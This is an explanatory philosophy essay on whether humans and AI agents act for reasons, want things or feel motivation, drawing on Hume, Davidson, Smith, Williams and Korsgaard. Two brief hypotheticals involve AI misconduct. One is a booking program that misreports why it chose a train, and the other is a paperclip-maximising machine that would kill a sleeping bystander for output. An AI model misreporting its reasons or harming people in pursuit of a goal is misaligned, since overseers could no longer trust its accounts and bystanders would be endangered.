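# Subjective motivation, understanding and intentional action in humans and machines

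## Three meanings of "subjective motivation"

The philosophy of action studies what it is to do something on purpose, and how an agent's wants, beliefs and intentions explain what the agent does. It overlaps with the theory of practical reason, the human capacity to settle what to do by reflection (Wallace and Kiesewetter, 2024, *Practical Reason*). Many philosophers in both fields hold that nobody acts for a reason without wanting something. Some add that wanting involves feeling, and others that a mind to which nothing matters could not understand anything. Philosophers developed these views with humans and sometimes other animals in mind, and now also apply them to computer programs that pursue goals.

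Suppose Ines has a meeting in Berlin at two o'clock. At breakfast she reads that the airline has cancelled her flight from Munich, so she looks up the trains and buys a seat on one that arrives at half past twelve. Her colleague Tom is going to the same meeting. He has told a software agent, a program that can use websites and a payment card, to get him to Berlin by two. Tom never mentioned trains, but the program retrieves the same cancellation notice, searches the same timetable and buys the seat next to hers. *Agency in Humans and AI* (Chai and Railton, 2025) describes a similar program that, when asked for a cinema ticket, checks showtimes and reviews, takes the user's known preferences into account and pays, without step-by-step instructions.

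The claim that Ines's motivation was subjective and the program's was not could mean three things. It could mean that she wanted to be in Berlin, whereas the program was only carrying out somebody else's wish. It could mean that she knew what she was doing, and why, without having to look it up. Or it could mean that her stomach sank at the notice and she felt relief when the confirmation came. Evidence for one of these is often no evidence for the others.

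### The agent's own, known from the inside, felt

Ownership is the least clear of the three ideas. In the weakest sense, a motivation is an agent's own if it is a state of that agent and explains what the agent does. People usually mean something stronger, sometimes that the goal did not come from somebody else. Chai and Railton observe that human operators still set most of the goals of AI systems, and that the systems are free to choose only sub-goals and plans. Tom, for example, set the goal of being in Berlin by two, and the program contributed the plan to take the train. But the source of the goal cannot be the whole difference between the program and a human agent, because a human secretary who books Tom's train also works towards a goal that Tom supplied.

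At other times people mean that the agent endorses the motivation. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt illustrated this with an unwilling addict, who craves a drug and wishes he did not. Frankfurt wrote in a 1971 paper that the addict may say he is moved by "a force other than his own" (quoted on a Pomona College course page). No one else told him to want the drug, yet he disowns the craving. So a motivation can arise within an agent without the agent endorsing it.

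An agent knows its motivation from the inside if it can tell what it is trying to do without inferring this from its own behaviour. Ines does not have to check her bank statement to find out that she is buying a ticket. Elizabeth Anscombe called this knowledge of one's own intentional actions "practical knowledge". Tom's program can print a record of its steps, but a record that anyone could read is not knowledge from the inside, and showing that the program has such knowledge would take further argument.

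An agent feels a motivation when there is something it is like to have it, such as the tug of wanting to be on time. Feeling and self-knowledge go together so often that writers treat them as one thing. Hume, for example, defined the will as "the internal impression we feel and are conscious of" when we knowingly act (*Treatise of Human Nature*, "Of liberty and necessity").

Each of the three can still occur alone. A cook adds spice to a stew to improve the taste, without being aware at that moment of the wish and belief behind the action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* takes the example from Donald Davidson, who required only that the cook would have reasoned his way to adding the spice if he had been aware of that wish and belief. The motivation is the cook's own, since he wants good stew and would endorse adding the spice if asked, but he does not notice the motivation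 and need not feel it.

Suppose a woman turns back every morning to check that the gas is off. Years ago she did it out of fear, but the fear has gone and she now regards the habit as a nuisance. She still knows, without having to watch herself, that she is walking back to check the gas. She knows her motivation from the inside but neither feels nor endorses it. By contrast, a patient who comes home after weeks on an opioid painkiller, and has never heard that it causes dependence, may feel a restless pull that keeps him pacing the flat without knowing what he is after. He would disown the craving if somebody explained it to him.

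Anyone committed to the view that motivation involves feeling will doubt the example of the woman and the gas. Hume allowed that a passion can soften until it becomes "in a manner, imperceptible", so perhaps a trace of the old fear survives. That reply is hard to refute, but a feeling too faint for its owner to notice cannot be what people report when they say that they feel motivated.

### Reasons, desires and feelings

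The word "reason" is also ambiguous. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action, whether or not it motivates anyone. A motivating reason is a reason for which an agent acts. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a finance minister who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. The fact that the tax will reduce obesity in children is a normative reason to introduce it. If a corrupt minister introduces it because it will help her husband's low-sugar drinks company, that is her motivating reason.

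The two also differ when an agent makes a mistake. If the airline sent Ines the notice in error, there was no cancellation to count in favour of the train. Something still moved her to buy the ticket, but philosophers disagree about what to call her reason. Davidson explained an intentional action by a desire and a belief that cause it, so for him her reason was that pair of mental states. Most recent writers say it was the consideration she had in mind, the supposed cancellation.

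The same literature also uses "subjective" in other ways. A "subjective reason" is something an agent believes, perhaps wrongly, that might make it reasonable to act. Wiland (2015), in *Reasons for action*, calls philosophers "subjectivists" if they think that people have reason to do only what they want. Both uses concern which reasons there are, not whether an agent owns, knows or feels what moves it.

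An intentional action is something an agent does on purpose, as opposed to a reflex, an accident or a side effect. Ludwig Wittgenstein asked what is left over if one subtracts the fact that a person's arm goes up from the fact that the person raises it. Something must be left, because a sleeper's arm may also go up when somebody tickles him. Whether an action is intentional also depends on how one describes it. In an example of Davidson's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action*, someone flips a switch, turns on the light and thereby alerts a burglar. The person turned on the light intentionally but alerted the burglar unintentionally.

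Philosophers say that beliefs and desires differ in their direction of fit. A belief should match the world, while a desire calls for the world to match it. If Ines believes that the flight is cancelled and it is not, her belief is at fault. If she wants to be in Berlin by two and is still in Munich, her situation has to change, and nothing is wrong with her desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) likens beliefs to declarative sentences and desires to imperatives, but notes that philosophers have not agreed on what the comparison literally means.

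Direction of fit involves no feeling. PhilPapers' *desire and motivation*, a page in an online index of philosophy, notes that philosophers often use "desire" in a similar way, as a technical term for any mental state that motivates. Such a state, which we can call a thin desire, combines with beliefs to produce action towards a goal, whether or not its owner feels anything. A felt desire consists in feelings of attraction or aversion, or disposes its owner to have them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of Nora, who wants tea, contains both. She is disposed to make herself a cup, which is enough for a thin desire, and she also finds the thought of tea pleasant and the lack of it unpleasant.

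*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal liability for AI agents, uses only the thin sense. It treats AI agents as goal-oriented because they behave in complex ways that tend to bring about particular states of affairs, and does not claim that they feel anything when a goal is thwarted. Not everyone accepts that desire is fundamentally a matter of motivation. *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires* (Lauria and Deonna, 2017) lists that idea as the main dogma about desire and contrasts it with the view that desires are positive evaluations.

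Affect is experience, such as pleasure, pain, fear or attraction, that presents its object as good or bad. Its valence is its positive or negative character. Affect is one part of phenomenal consciousness, the property that a state has when there is something it is like to be in it. Many conscious experiences, such as seeing that a departures board is blue, seem to have little or no valence, so a machine could in principle have experiences and still feel no pull towards anything. Chai and Railton distinguish phenomenal consciousness from access consciousness, which they describe as a being's capacity to represent its own mental states and use that self-awareness to guide thought and action. They find little reason at present to attribute phenomenal consciousness to AI agents, though they stress how poorly anyone understands it. They see possible beginnings of access consciousness in systems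 that build models of themselves.

### The standard view of agency

Most arguments about what agents need either start from a standard view of agency or attack it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy divides this view into a conception and a theory. According to the conception, a being has agency just in case it can act intentionally, and even unintentional actions, such as alerting a burglar by turning on a light, derive from intentional ones. The theory adds that something is an intentional action if it was caused in the right way by desires, beliefs or intentions that make sense of it from the agent's point of view. A philosopher can keep the conception and drop the theory, for instance by explaining actions through their goals without treating those goals as causes.

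Neither part requires feeling. Critics have argued that the causal theory requires too little of human agents and too much of simpler ones. David Velleman argued that if a person can disown the states that cause a movement, as Frankfurt's addict does, those states are not enough to make the person a participant. Alfred Mele replied that such a person does participate, though defectively, and that a theory of intentional action need not also be a theory of self-control. Barandiaran and colleagues credit even bacteria with a minimal agency, which involves no mental representation of goals. A bacterium regulates its exchanges with its surroundings and sustains itself through its metabolism. By that standard, Tom's program is not even a minimal agent, because it has no metabolism.

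Whether the standard view allows for artificial agents depends on what it takes to have a belief or a desire. On Daniel Dennett's account, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well, so there is no obvious bar to artificial agents. Realists also require internal states with the right content. List (2025) takes a realist view in *Can AI systems have free will?*. He defines a belief as a representation of what things are like, and a desire as a representation of a target state or a ranking of such states. He treats successful explanations in terms of these states as evidence that the states exist, much as successful explanations in terms of gravity are evidence of gravity. He judges that many AI systems have beliefs and desires in this sense.

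*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, finding no strong evidence that AI systems have the agency that people attribute to them in some contexts. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) distinguishes states that have meaning for the subject who is in them from states whose meaning comes from users and interpreters. List's notion of desire is thin in any case. If he is right, Tom's program may well have a desire to get Tom to Berlin, but it remains open whether the program feels anything and whose goal it is pursuing.

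### Three kinds of AI system

A language model is a large neural network, a mathematical function with a huge number of adjustable numbers. Developers train it on enormous amounts of text to predict the next word or piece of a word. It produces whole passages by making one prediction after another. On its own, it can act only by responding to prompts.

A language agent is a program that runs such a model in a loop, with memory, tools and a stated goal. The model produces some text, and the surrounding program carries out any request in the text, such as a timetable search, then returns the result to the model as input for the next step. Tom's booking program works like this. Engineers routinely call such programs agents, but *(No) Separation of Concerns* (2026) points out that agency means something rather different in philosophy, so calling them agents does not establish whether they perform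 intentional actions.

A reward-trained agent learns by reinforcement learning. It tries out behaviour and receives a numerical reward, and a training procedure then makes behaviour that earned more reward more likely. AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played many games against itself and used the wins and losses to develop policies for choosing moves. The categories overlap because developers also use reinforcement learning, often with feedback from human judges, to train language models. The model inside Tom's program may well have been trained this way.

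### Five separate claims

Someone who thinks that Ines acted and that the program merely ran may have any of these claims in mind:

- Acting for a reason requires a desire. A related claim concerns normative reasons: that they depend on what Bernard Williams called the agent's motivational set, meaning everything that can already move that agent, from desires to loyalties and projects.
- Desire requires feeling, so that a thin desire is not really a desire.
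- Intentional action requires self-awareness, at least of what one is doing.
- Understanding requires caring. A system to which nothing matters might produce correct sentences about cancelled flights and grasp none of them.
- The goals must be the agent's own. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (2026) reports the neuroscientist Anil Seth's view that most current "agentic AI" lacks "endogenous goals".

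One argument against the program combines the claims about desire and feeling: acting for a reason requires a desire, desire requires feeling, and the program feels nothing, so it does not act for a reason. The argument is valid, but a defender of thin desires will deny that desire requires feeling. A machine that did feel real alarm at a cancellation, but only ever in the service of errands its owner had installed, could still lack goals of its own. These requirements also apply to people. If agents had to notice and feel every motive on which they act intentionally, Davidson's cook would not have seasoned the stew on purpose.

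## Whether acting for a reason requires a desire

If somebody asks Ines why she bought the train ticket, she will probably mention the cancelled flight. Many philosophers would add that the cancellation could not have motivated her by itself, since a person with no interest in the Berlin meeting could have read the same notice and not bought a ticket. They think Ines has a desire that this person lacks. The view goes back to Hume, although most of its defenders no longer rely on his arguments.

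### Hume on reason and passion

Hume's main claim in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of the *Treatise*, is that reason alone never moves anyone to act. According to Hume, we reason either about relations between ideas, as in arithmetic, or about causes and effects. A merchant adds up what he owes, but only because he wants to know what sum will settle the debt. Learning that one thing causes another will not move us either if we are indifferent to both. The impulse to act comes from the prospect of pleasure or pain, and reasoning only directs it.

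Hume then argues that reason cannot restrain a passion. To do so, it would need its own opposing impulse, and that impulse alone would have been enough to produce an action. He says that people who think reason has overcome a passion have mistaken a calm passion, such as the love of life or kindness to children, for reason. He adds that we know these calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel.

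A rationalist can object that Hume assumes too narrow a role for reason. Perhaps causal knowledge does not motivate an indifferent person, but other beliefs might, such as the belief that one owes a sick friend a visit. Hume has a further argument meant to cover all beliefs. He says that a passion represents nothing, so it cannot conflict with the truth. In his view, being angry no more refers to something else than being thirsty or over five feet tall does. This is hard to accept, because angry people are angry with someone about something, and Ines's wish to be in Berlin is about Berlin.

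Modern Humeans have therefore kept the conclusion and looked for a better contrast between desires and beliefs. In *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, Sobel and Copp (2001) describe direction of fit as the most influential modern version of what Hume was looking for. *Hume and the Debate on 'Motivating Reasons'* (2009) argues that Hume himself has no place in the modern debates about motivation in which people invoke him.

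### Davidson on reasons as causes

In the middle of the twentieth century, many philosophers thought that reasons could not be causes. *Reasons, actions, and the will*, a chapter on the history of the question, gives Davidson most of the credit for overturning that consensus. He did so in a 1963 paper, "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which is the first essay in his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001).

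Davidson says that whenever someone does something for a reason, they have a "pro attitude" towards actions of a certain kind and believe that their action is of that kind. He calls this pair the primary reason. He uses "pro attitude" broadly, to include urges and passing fancies as well as moral views, aesthetic principles and economic prejudices, so long as these are the agent's attitudes towards actions. The agent need not think the action worthwhile. For example, a man may have a lifelong yen to drink a can of paint without believing it worth doing, even at the moment he gives in.

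Davidson adds that the primary reason causes the action. He needs this because people can have a reason to do something and yet do it for a different reason. Suppose a woman is poisoning Charles, who is in pain. She wants to spare him the pain, and she also wants him out of the way. Each motive makes sense of the poisoning, and she may be wrong about which of them made her do it. If an explanation only had to make sense of the action, she could not be wrong about this. For Davidson, the motive she acted on is the one that caused her to act.

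Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by placing it in a context. In A. I. Melden's example, a driver raises his arm near a turning, and the context makes this a signal. Davidson replied that the context shows that the driver had a reason to raise his arm, but not that he raised it for that reason. The driver could have known about the turning and been waving to a friend instead.

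Melden had also challenged anyone who believed in mental causes to identify a particular feeling or experience that comes before the driver's arm goes up. Davidson thought this was easy, because at some moment the driver noticed the turning, and that is when he signalled. Davidson suggested that philosophers had missed this event because they were looking for something like a stab or a qualm. So he denied from the start that the cause has to be a feeling, and his became the most influential causal theory of action.

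Davidson came to stress, however, that causation alone is not enough. In an example he takes from Daniel Bennett, a man shoots at someone and misses, but the shot stampedes a herd of wild pigs, which trample the intended victim to death. The man's desire for the death led to it, yet one hesitates to say that he killed the victim intentionally. The philosopher David Armstrong proposed that the causes must roughly follow the plan in the agent's practical reasoning. This condition excludes the case because the stampede was not part of the man's plan.

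Davidson's own example is more difficult. A climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. This desire and belief unnerve him so much that his grip loosens. They have caused the movement they gave him a reason to make, but he did not let go on purpose. Requiring the belief and desire to first cause a desire to let go does not help, because that desire could unnerve him too. Davidson wrote that he despaired of spelling out the right way for attitudes to cause actions, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls such deviant causal chains the most serious problem for the standard theory.

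The climber case is a problem for the view that an action is intentional whenever a suitable desire and belief cause it. It does not show that people can act for reasons without desires. Requiring the climber to feel something would not solve the problem, since he felt a great deal, and his nervousness made him lose control of the movement.

### Smith's argument

Davidson's case for including a pro attitude rests largely on the lack of a better account of the "because" in "she did it because". Michael Smith tried to prove the point directly in *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987). His argument has three premises:

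1. To have a motivating reason is, among other things, to have a goal.
2. To have a goal is to be in a state that the world must fit.
3. To be in a state that the world must fit is to desire.

It follows that anyone who has a motivating reason has a desire. A belief could not take the desire's place because, as Smith puts it in a line Wiest quotes in a student journal, beliefs are "not the right kind of state to embody the having of goals". The argument does not depend on any view about causation, so deviant causal chains are not an objection to it.

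People sometimes act with no goal in view, as when they doodle while on the phone or smash a plate in a rage. These cases do not threaten the premise about goals because, as *Reasons, Desire and Intentional Actions* (Alvarez 2008) points out, people do not normally do such things for a reason either. The goal also need not cross the agent's mind. In an example of Smith's that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy repeats, a vain man chooses a shop because it has a mirror, and it never occurs to him that this is why. A more serious difficulty for the premise concerns what "motivating reason" refers to, and is discussed below with Alvarez's own view.

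Defending the premise about fit requires an account of fit, and Elizabeth Anscombe gave the standard picture. A man goes shopping with a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. If the shopping doesn't match the list, the man has made a mistake in his shopping, but if the detective's record doesn't match the shopping, the mistake is in the record. Smith turned this picture into a claim about how beliefs and desires behave. If someone believes it is raining but seems to perceive that it is not, the belief tends to disappear. If someone wants it to rain and has the same perception, the desire tends to endure and disposes the person to bring rain about if there is a way.

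Sobel and Copp object that the definition misclassifies some beliefs and desires. An experienced driver who sees what look like puddles on a hot road has no tendency to stop believing that the road is dry. The definition could require that the driver trust the perception, but trusting it amounts to believing that the road is wet, so the definition of belief would be circular. Some desires also behave as the definition says beliefs should. A fair-weather football fan wants the San Francisco 49ers to win, but loses that desire as soon as they start losing.

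These cases are a bigger problem for Smith's definition than for his argument. He offered the formula as a rough one, and he doesn't have to define belief without mentioning other mental states. One can explain belief, desire and perception together by their relations to one another, as one explains the pieces in chess. The fickle fan does want the team to win for as long as the desire lasts. The argument depends on a real difference between registering how things are and tending to change them, which the counterexamples do not disprove.

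The premise that every state of this kind is a desire is false if "desire" has its everyday meaning, because intentions call for the world to match them but are not desires. Sobel and Copp point out that a new desire not to visit Paris tends to drive out an intention to go there, whereas two conflicting desires can coexist. Hopes and wishes raise the same problem. Smith responded by borrowing Davidson's term and restating the theory as one about pro attitudes. According to lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare, Smith has to be careful here, because if whatever gets a person to act counts as a desire, it is trivially true that every action has a desire behind it. Philosophers also dispute whether pro attitudes are fundamentally one state of mind or many, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports.

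The restated claim is weak, but it does rule out the idea that a person with no goal could take in some facts and act for a reason.

### Desires that arrive with the reason

Thomas Nagel, in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), accepted that a desire is present whenever somebody acts intentionally, but denied that it must play any part in explaining the action. Some desires, like hunger, simply come over us, while we arrive at others by deliberating. Suppose a man realises that he will need Italian when he moves to Turin next year, and signs up for lessons. We can say that he wants to provide for his future, but on Nagel's view we may be saying only that the thought of his future moved him. We ascribe the desire because the thought moved him, so we cannot then use it to show that the thought needed a desire in order to move him. *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* makes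 the related objection that Humeans waver between treating a desire as a real event with causal power and treating it as something their theory obliges them to find.

Smith can accept much of Nagel's view, because Smith's three premises concern what motivation consists in. The man who signs up for Italian has a goal and therefore a desire, whatever produced it. Smith combines the Humean theory with a rationalist view of morality, and in 2024 he still thought Hume was right about the nature of motivation.

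The drawback of this answer is that it gives up the part of Hume's view that rationalists most wanted to deny. Philip Pettit complained at once, in *Humeans, anti-humeans, and motivation* (1987), that Smith had not brought out the central issue, let alone settled it in the Humeans' favour. Sinhababu defends a stronger theory, which adds that reasoning can change a person's desires only if it starts from a desire. If that is right, the man with the Italian lessons must already have wanted something, perhaps for his life in Turin to go well. Nagel would call this another ascribed desire. Smith's argument cannot settle that dispute, which is close to the one between Bernard Williams and Christine Korsgaard over what reasons people have.

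Nagel also challenged Humeans to explain how desires for ends motivate people to take the means. Thirst naturally moves people to drink, but how does it move someone to put a coin in a drinks machine? A Humean could say that human psychology just happens to turn a desire for an end and a belief about the means into motivation to take the means. Nagel and Korsgaard reply that this makes our being so motivated a lucky accident. One can imagine creatures whose thirst moves them to do whatever they think will keep them from drinking. Nagel and Korsgaard explain why our pattern is rational and theirs deranged by appealing to practical reason, through which we recognise that we ought to take the means to our ends and are moved to do so. If reason can supply the motive even for buying a drink, Humeans can no longer rely on the kind of example that best supports their view.

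Finlay, in *Motivation to the Means*, answers that there is no gap for reason to bridge. Suppose a parent wants her children to be happy. Their happiness is not something she can do, so her desire must motivate her towards making them happy. A means is just something one believes would bring about the end, or help to. Motivation towards an end is therefore already motivation towards what one takes to be the means. Putting a coin in the machine seems remote from thirst only when it is described unhelpfully. If somebody asks the man what he is doing, he will say that he is getting a drink.

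Motivation in this sense need not lead to outward behaviour. Finlay imagines Jason, who desires his brother's wife but never acts on it. The desire may still affect his thinking. For example, while considering a job abroad, he might find himself counting the separation from her against it, before recoiling from the idea.

Finlay holds that anyone who desires an end is necessarily motivated towards what they believe to be the means, which seems a little too strong. Davidson noticed that a person may want something, believe that a certain action is the best way to get it, and fail to connect the two. Finlay can reply that such a person will at least look for means, but that is not yet motivation towards the one she already knows about. The lapse is a failure of reason, as rationalists will say, but it resembles failing to draw a conclusion from two premises one believes, and drawing a conclusion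 does not seem to require an extra motive. The Humean account of means and ends survives if "necessarily" is weakened to "normally".

### Besires

Smith's argument also assumes that a state which sets a goal is not also a belief. Some philosophers think one state can be both, and call it a "besire". PhilPapers lists them as one of the two main camps opposed to the Humean theory. Suppose a nurse sees that a patient is frightened and needs company, and sits down by the bed. The besire view holds that seeing the situation in that way includes an inclination to sit down, and that a colleague who noticed the fear but had no such inclination would not see quite what the nurse sees.

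Smith's definition does not require a besire to both vanish and endure in the face of the same evidence, so it does not rule out besires on this ground. The two halves of a besire have different contents. The nurse believes that the patient needs company, and wants the patient to have it. Evidence that the patient is alone gives the nurse no reason to drop either the belief or the desire.

Smith's *The Moral Problem* (1994) gives a better Humean answer, which is that the belief and the desire can occur separately. At the end of a terrible month, the same nurse may judge just as firmly that the patient needs company but have no inclination to provide it, as happens to people with depression. A besire theorist can insist that she no longer sees the patient's need in the same way, but if the missing motivation is the only sign of the difference, this reply assumes what it is meant to show. Even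 if besires exist, they do little to undermine the claim that agents need desires. Half of a besire is a state that the world must fit, so anyone who acted from one would still have a desire in the thin sense, even though that desire would also be a belief.

### Acting for facts

Jonathan Dancy and Maria Alvarez hold that people's reasons for acting are facts, or what they take to be facts, rather than states of mind. Alvarez imagines selling her car because it will save her money. The sale's saving her money counts in favour of it, and her wanting to save money is not a further point in its favour. She agrees that the saving would not move her if she did not want to save, but she treats this desire as a condition for the saving to be her reason, not as the reason itself.

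People do say "my reason for running was that I wanted to catch the train". Alvarez takes this as a statement of a goal, because the runner could just as well say that she ran in order to catch the train. If her reason was that she was late, she couldn't reword it this way, because she didn't run in order to be late.

The premise that having a motivating reason involves having a goal is ambiguous. If the reason is a state of the agent, as Smith intends, the goal may be part of it. If the reason is that it is late, it contains no goal. Finlay, who sides with the Humeans about desire, thinks that Smith was wrong to identify the motivating reason with the state that motivates, and that both the state and its content motivate us, in different ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise treats the causal theory as compatible with the view that reasons are what our mental states represent.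 In *Internalising Practical Reasons*, Stout (2004) is uneasy about saying that the state of believing causes the action while the thing believed justifies it, because the justifying reason's role would then end before the action starts.

That worry concerns the role of facts in the causal explanation of action and leaves the need for a goal intact. Alvarez agrees with the Humeans about goals more than her opening suggests. She accepts that what we want motivates us, as the thing for the sake of which we act, and that our wanting it helps to explain what we do. One can therefore repair Smith's premise by saying that nobody acts for a motivating reason without having a goal. The rest of the argument still works, and it shows that acting for a reason requires a desire, whether or not the desire is itself the reason.

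These arguments leave only a weak sense of "desire". Alvarez observes that people who make the Humean claim usually mean "want" in a sense in which a patient can want to go to the dentist while finding the prospect repugnant. None of Smith's three premises is about feeling, and elsewhere in the same article he argued against the idea that desires are feelings. Davidson offers some support for the view that wanting involves more, since he counted the expression of a desire in feelings among the essential criteria for having one. But that is a claim about what desires are like, and it needs a separate argument.

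### Whether a robot acts for reasons

Sandis (2021), in *Do Robots Act for Reasons?*, explains the behaviour of machines by structuring causes, such as their programming, and triggering causes in their surroundings at the time. Even a thermostat's behaviour has both kinds of cause, but a reason that explains behaviour need not be one the agent acts on. If Sandis misses a lecture because he overslept, the oversleeping explains his absence but isn't his reason for staying away, whereas if he sees his doctor because he keeps oversleeping, it is a consideration he acts on. He asks whether a robot can ever act in light of considerations that it takes to favour what it does.

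A full causal explanation of a machine's behaviour does not show that the machine cannot act for a reason. Ines's behaviour also has structuring causes, including her upbringing and her employment contract, and if Davidson is right, her reasons are causes too. To tell whether a machine acts for a reason, we should look for a state that functions as a goal, a representation of some fact, and an action that results from how that fact bears on the goal.

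Tom's booking program is a fair candidate. If the train had reached Berlin at three, the program would presumably have looked for another. A vending machine responds to what people put into it in one fixed way, but the program could use the news of the cancellation to buy a train ticket, claim a refund or warn the people Tom is meeting, depending on the task. This is much more like treating the cancellation as a consideration. Davidson would have disagreed, because he thought that beliefs and desires require linguistic competence and that only humans have them. Linguistic competence less clearly separates humans from programs now that programs hold conversations, though it is debatable whether fluent text amounts to competence in his sense.

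His two problem cases also apply to the program. Suppose it misread the notice, fell into an error routine, and the routine happened to buy the right seat. The purchase would serve the program's goal, much as the climber's loosened grip served his, but the program would not have made it for a reason. Or suppose the program reports that it chose the train because of the cancellation, when it actually did so out of a habit of booking trains that it acquired in training. Then it is like the woman who poisons Charles and names the kinder motive. To find out which consideration had an effect, one would have to change the notice and see whether the booking changed, or examine the program's internal workings.

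Whether a robot can act for a reason depends largely on what "takes to favour" means. If the robot has to judge explicitly that the cancellation counts in favour of the train, the standard is so high that a dog fetching its lead because its owner has put her coat on would fail it. If the represented fact only has to guide the choice because it bears on a goal, some programs very probably pass. Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, argues that even responsiveness to moral reasons does not require consciousness. McAdam (2007), in *Self-Movement and Natural Normativity*, instead requires that the part causing the movement have the function of pursuing the whole agent's ends. He thinks robots can meet this condition, as teams and animals do.

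## Whether reasons depend on what the agent already wants

When people say that somebody has a reason to do something, they may mean that doing it would serve one of her motives, in which case the claim is false if she has no such motive. Or they may mean that she has the reason whatever she wants. Bernard Williams called these internal and external claims in his 1979 paper *Internal and external reasons*, and argued that no external claim is true. His subject is normative reasons, so Smith's argument that acting for a reason requires a desire doesn't settle whether he was right. Even if everyone who acts for a reason has some desire, they may have had better reason to do something else.

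### Williams's argument

On the simplest internal theory, people have a reason to do whatever would satisfy one of their desires. Williams thought this too crude. Suppose a man wants a gin and tonic and thinks the liquid in front of him is gin, but it is petrol. If he mixes it with tonic and drinks it, his desire and belief explain why, but it would be odd to say that he had a reason to drink petrol. Williams therefore holds that a desire gives no reason if it rests on a false belief, or if the agent is wrong that the action would satisfy it. People can also have reasons they don't know about. Once the airline had cancelled Ines's flight, she had a reason to look up the trains, even before she read about the cancellation.

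Williams also took a broad view of deliberation. Someone who wants an entertaining evening has to work out what would be entertaining, which is more than finding a means to a fixed end. Someone with two projects may see that she can do both by finishing one first. Vividly imagining an outcome can destroy the desire for it or create a new desire. So an agent may have an internal reason to do something she has no inclination to do, provided that sound deliberation, starting from her motivational set, could motivate her to do it.

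Bernard Williams takes his test case from a story by Henry James. Owen Wingrave's family insist that he has a reason to join the army, because all his male ancestors were soldiers and family pride demands it. Owen hates everything about military life, and no deliberation from what he cares about would lead him to enlist. His family would not withdraw their claim on learning this, so they must mean that he has an external reason, one that does not depend on what he already wants.

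Williams argues that if family honour is a reason for Owen to enlist, he must be able to enlist for that reason, and the reason would then help to explain what he did. But only something that motivates Owen can explain what he does on purpose. The family's claim is supposed to be true whatever motivates him, so its truth alone could never explain his enlisting, although his believing it could. If he came to believe it, he would presumably have some inclination to enlist, but then his motivational set would have changed and an internal claim would be true of him too.

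A stirring speech might bring Owen to believe his family's claim, but that would not show that they had been right. They need to claim that he would acquire the new motive by deliberating correctly. Williams asks what he would deliberate from. If Owen could reach the new motive by deliberating from what already moves him, he had an internal reason all along, and if he could not, he has nothing to deliberate from. Williams concludes that external claims are false, incoherent or misleading ways of saying something else. The family can still call Owen selfish or inconsiderate, but Williams calls the suggestion that he is irrational "bluff".

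The weak point in Williams's argument is the assumption that a person can come to see a reason correctly only by deliberating from motives he already has. John McDowell replied that someone might also do so through a conversion or a better upbringing. Williams would ask why we should call a person without that conversion irrational. McDowell did not insist that we should, and claimed only that the person was missing something.

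It is hard to be sure what a real person's motivational set lacks. Williams observes that if a man says persuasively that he has no interest in his health, we may still tell him that he has reason to take his medicine, because we suspect that at some level he wants to be well. We can remove this doubt by imagining a machine that predicts and plans without error and has a single final goal, to make as many paperclips as possible. The machine is about to pour concrete for a new factory on the spot where a bystander is asleep.

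On Williams's theory, the machine may have reasons to spare her, for instance if her death would lead a court to close the factory. But if nobody would ever find out, and moving her would mean making slightly fewer paperclips, it has no reason to spare her. Better deliberation wouldn't change this, because the machine can reason only from its goal of making paperclips, and there is no other reason for it to recognize. People could call it dangerous and switch it off, but they couldn't truthfully say it had made an error.

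### Whether pure reason could motivate

Christine Korsgaard replied to Williams in a 1986 paper, "Skepticism about Practical Reason", which Paul Russell sets out and then attacks in *Practical Reason and Motivational Scepticism*. Korsgaard separates doubts about whether reason alone can determine what we should do from doubts about whether it can move us to do it. She agrees with Williams that reasons must be able to motivate, but only in the sense that they must be able to motivate rational people. Rage, grief or illness can keep someone from taking an obvious means to her own end, and nobody infers that she had no reason to take it. So Owen's indifference to a consideration does not prove that it gives him no reason to act.

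Williams can answer that he never required reasons to succeed in motivating people, only that people could come to be motivated by them through deliberation. Korsgaard's main point is that the motivational set from which every rational being deliberates may include a capacity to be moved by pure practical reason, meaning principles that hold for any rational being whatever it wants. If there are such principles, they give everyone reasons that are internal by Williams's own definition. So his argument restricts reasons to an agent's particular concerns only if pure practical reason cannot motivate, and he gives no independent argument that it can't.

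Russell objects that Korsgaard explains how reason sometimes fails to move people but not how it ever succeeds. Similarly, dampness may explain why a flame fails to light something, but we can still ask how flames light dry things. Korsgaard compares practical reasoning with following a proof. A rational person who follows a sound argument believes the conclusion, and nobody asks for a special mechanism to explain how she gets from the argument to the belief. Russell thinks the comparison fails because believing a conclusion does not make a body move.

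This demand is fair, but we can easily imagine a machine that meets it. An engineer could write a program that checks each plan against a principle, such as whether every agent could act on it, and discards the plans that fail. A Humean would say that the engineer had given the program a thin desire to act only on plans that pass. Both sides could then agree that such agents are possible but would still disagree about whether an agent built without the check is less rational.

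If there are principles of pure practical reason and one of them protects bystanders, the paperclip machine does not reason perfectly. It is built to predict and plan perfectly, but not to respond to this kind of reason. It is less clear whether the machine *has* such a reason, because it may never have had the capacity to respond to one, unlike a rational person temporarily overcome by grief or rage. If there are no such principles, Williams's verdict stands. The 1986 paper does not settle the bystander's case, because it doesn't try to prove that the principles exist.

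### Agents and "shmagents"

Korsgaard tried to supply the missing principles in later work, above all in *Self-Constitution* (2009). Her theory is a form of constitutivism, which derives reasons from what it takes to be an agent. On her view, a movement is a person's own action only if its source is the person as a whole and not merely some impulse inside her. Korsgaard argues that a person must act on a principle to achieve that unity, and that the principle has to be Kant's categorical imperative, the requirement to act only on principles that we could will as universal laws.

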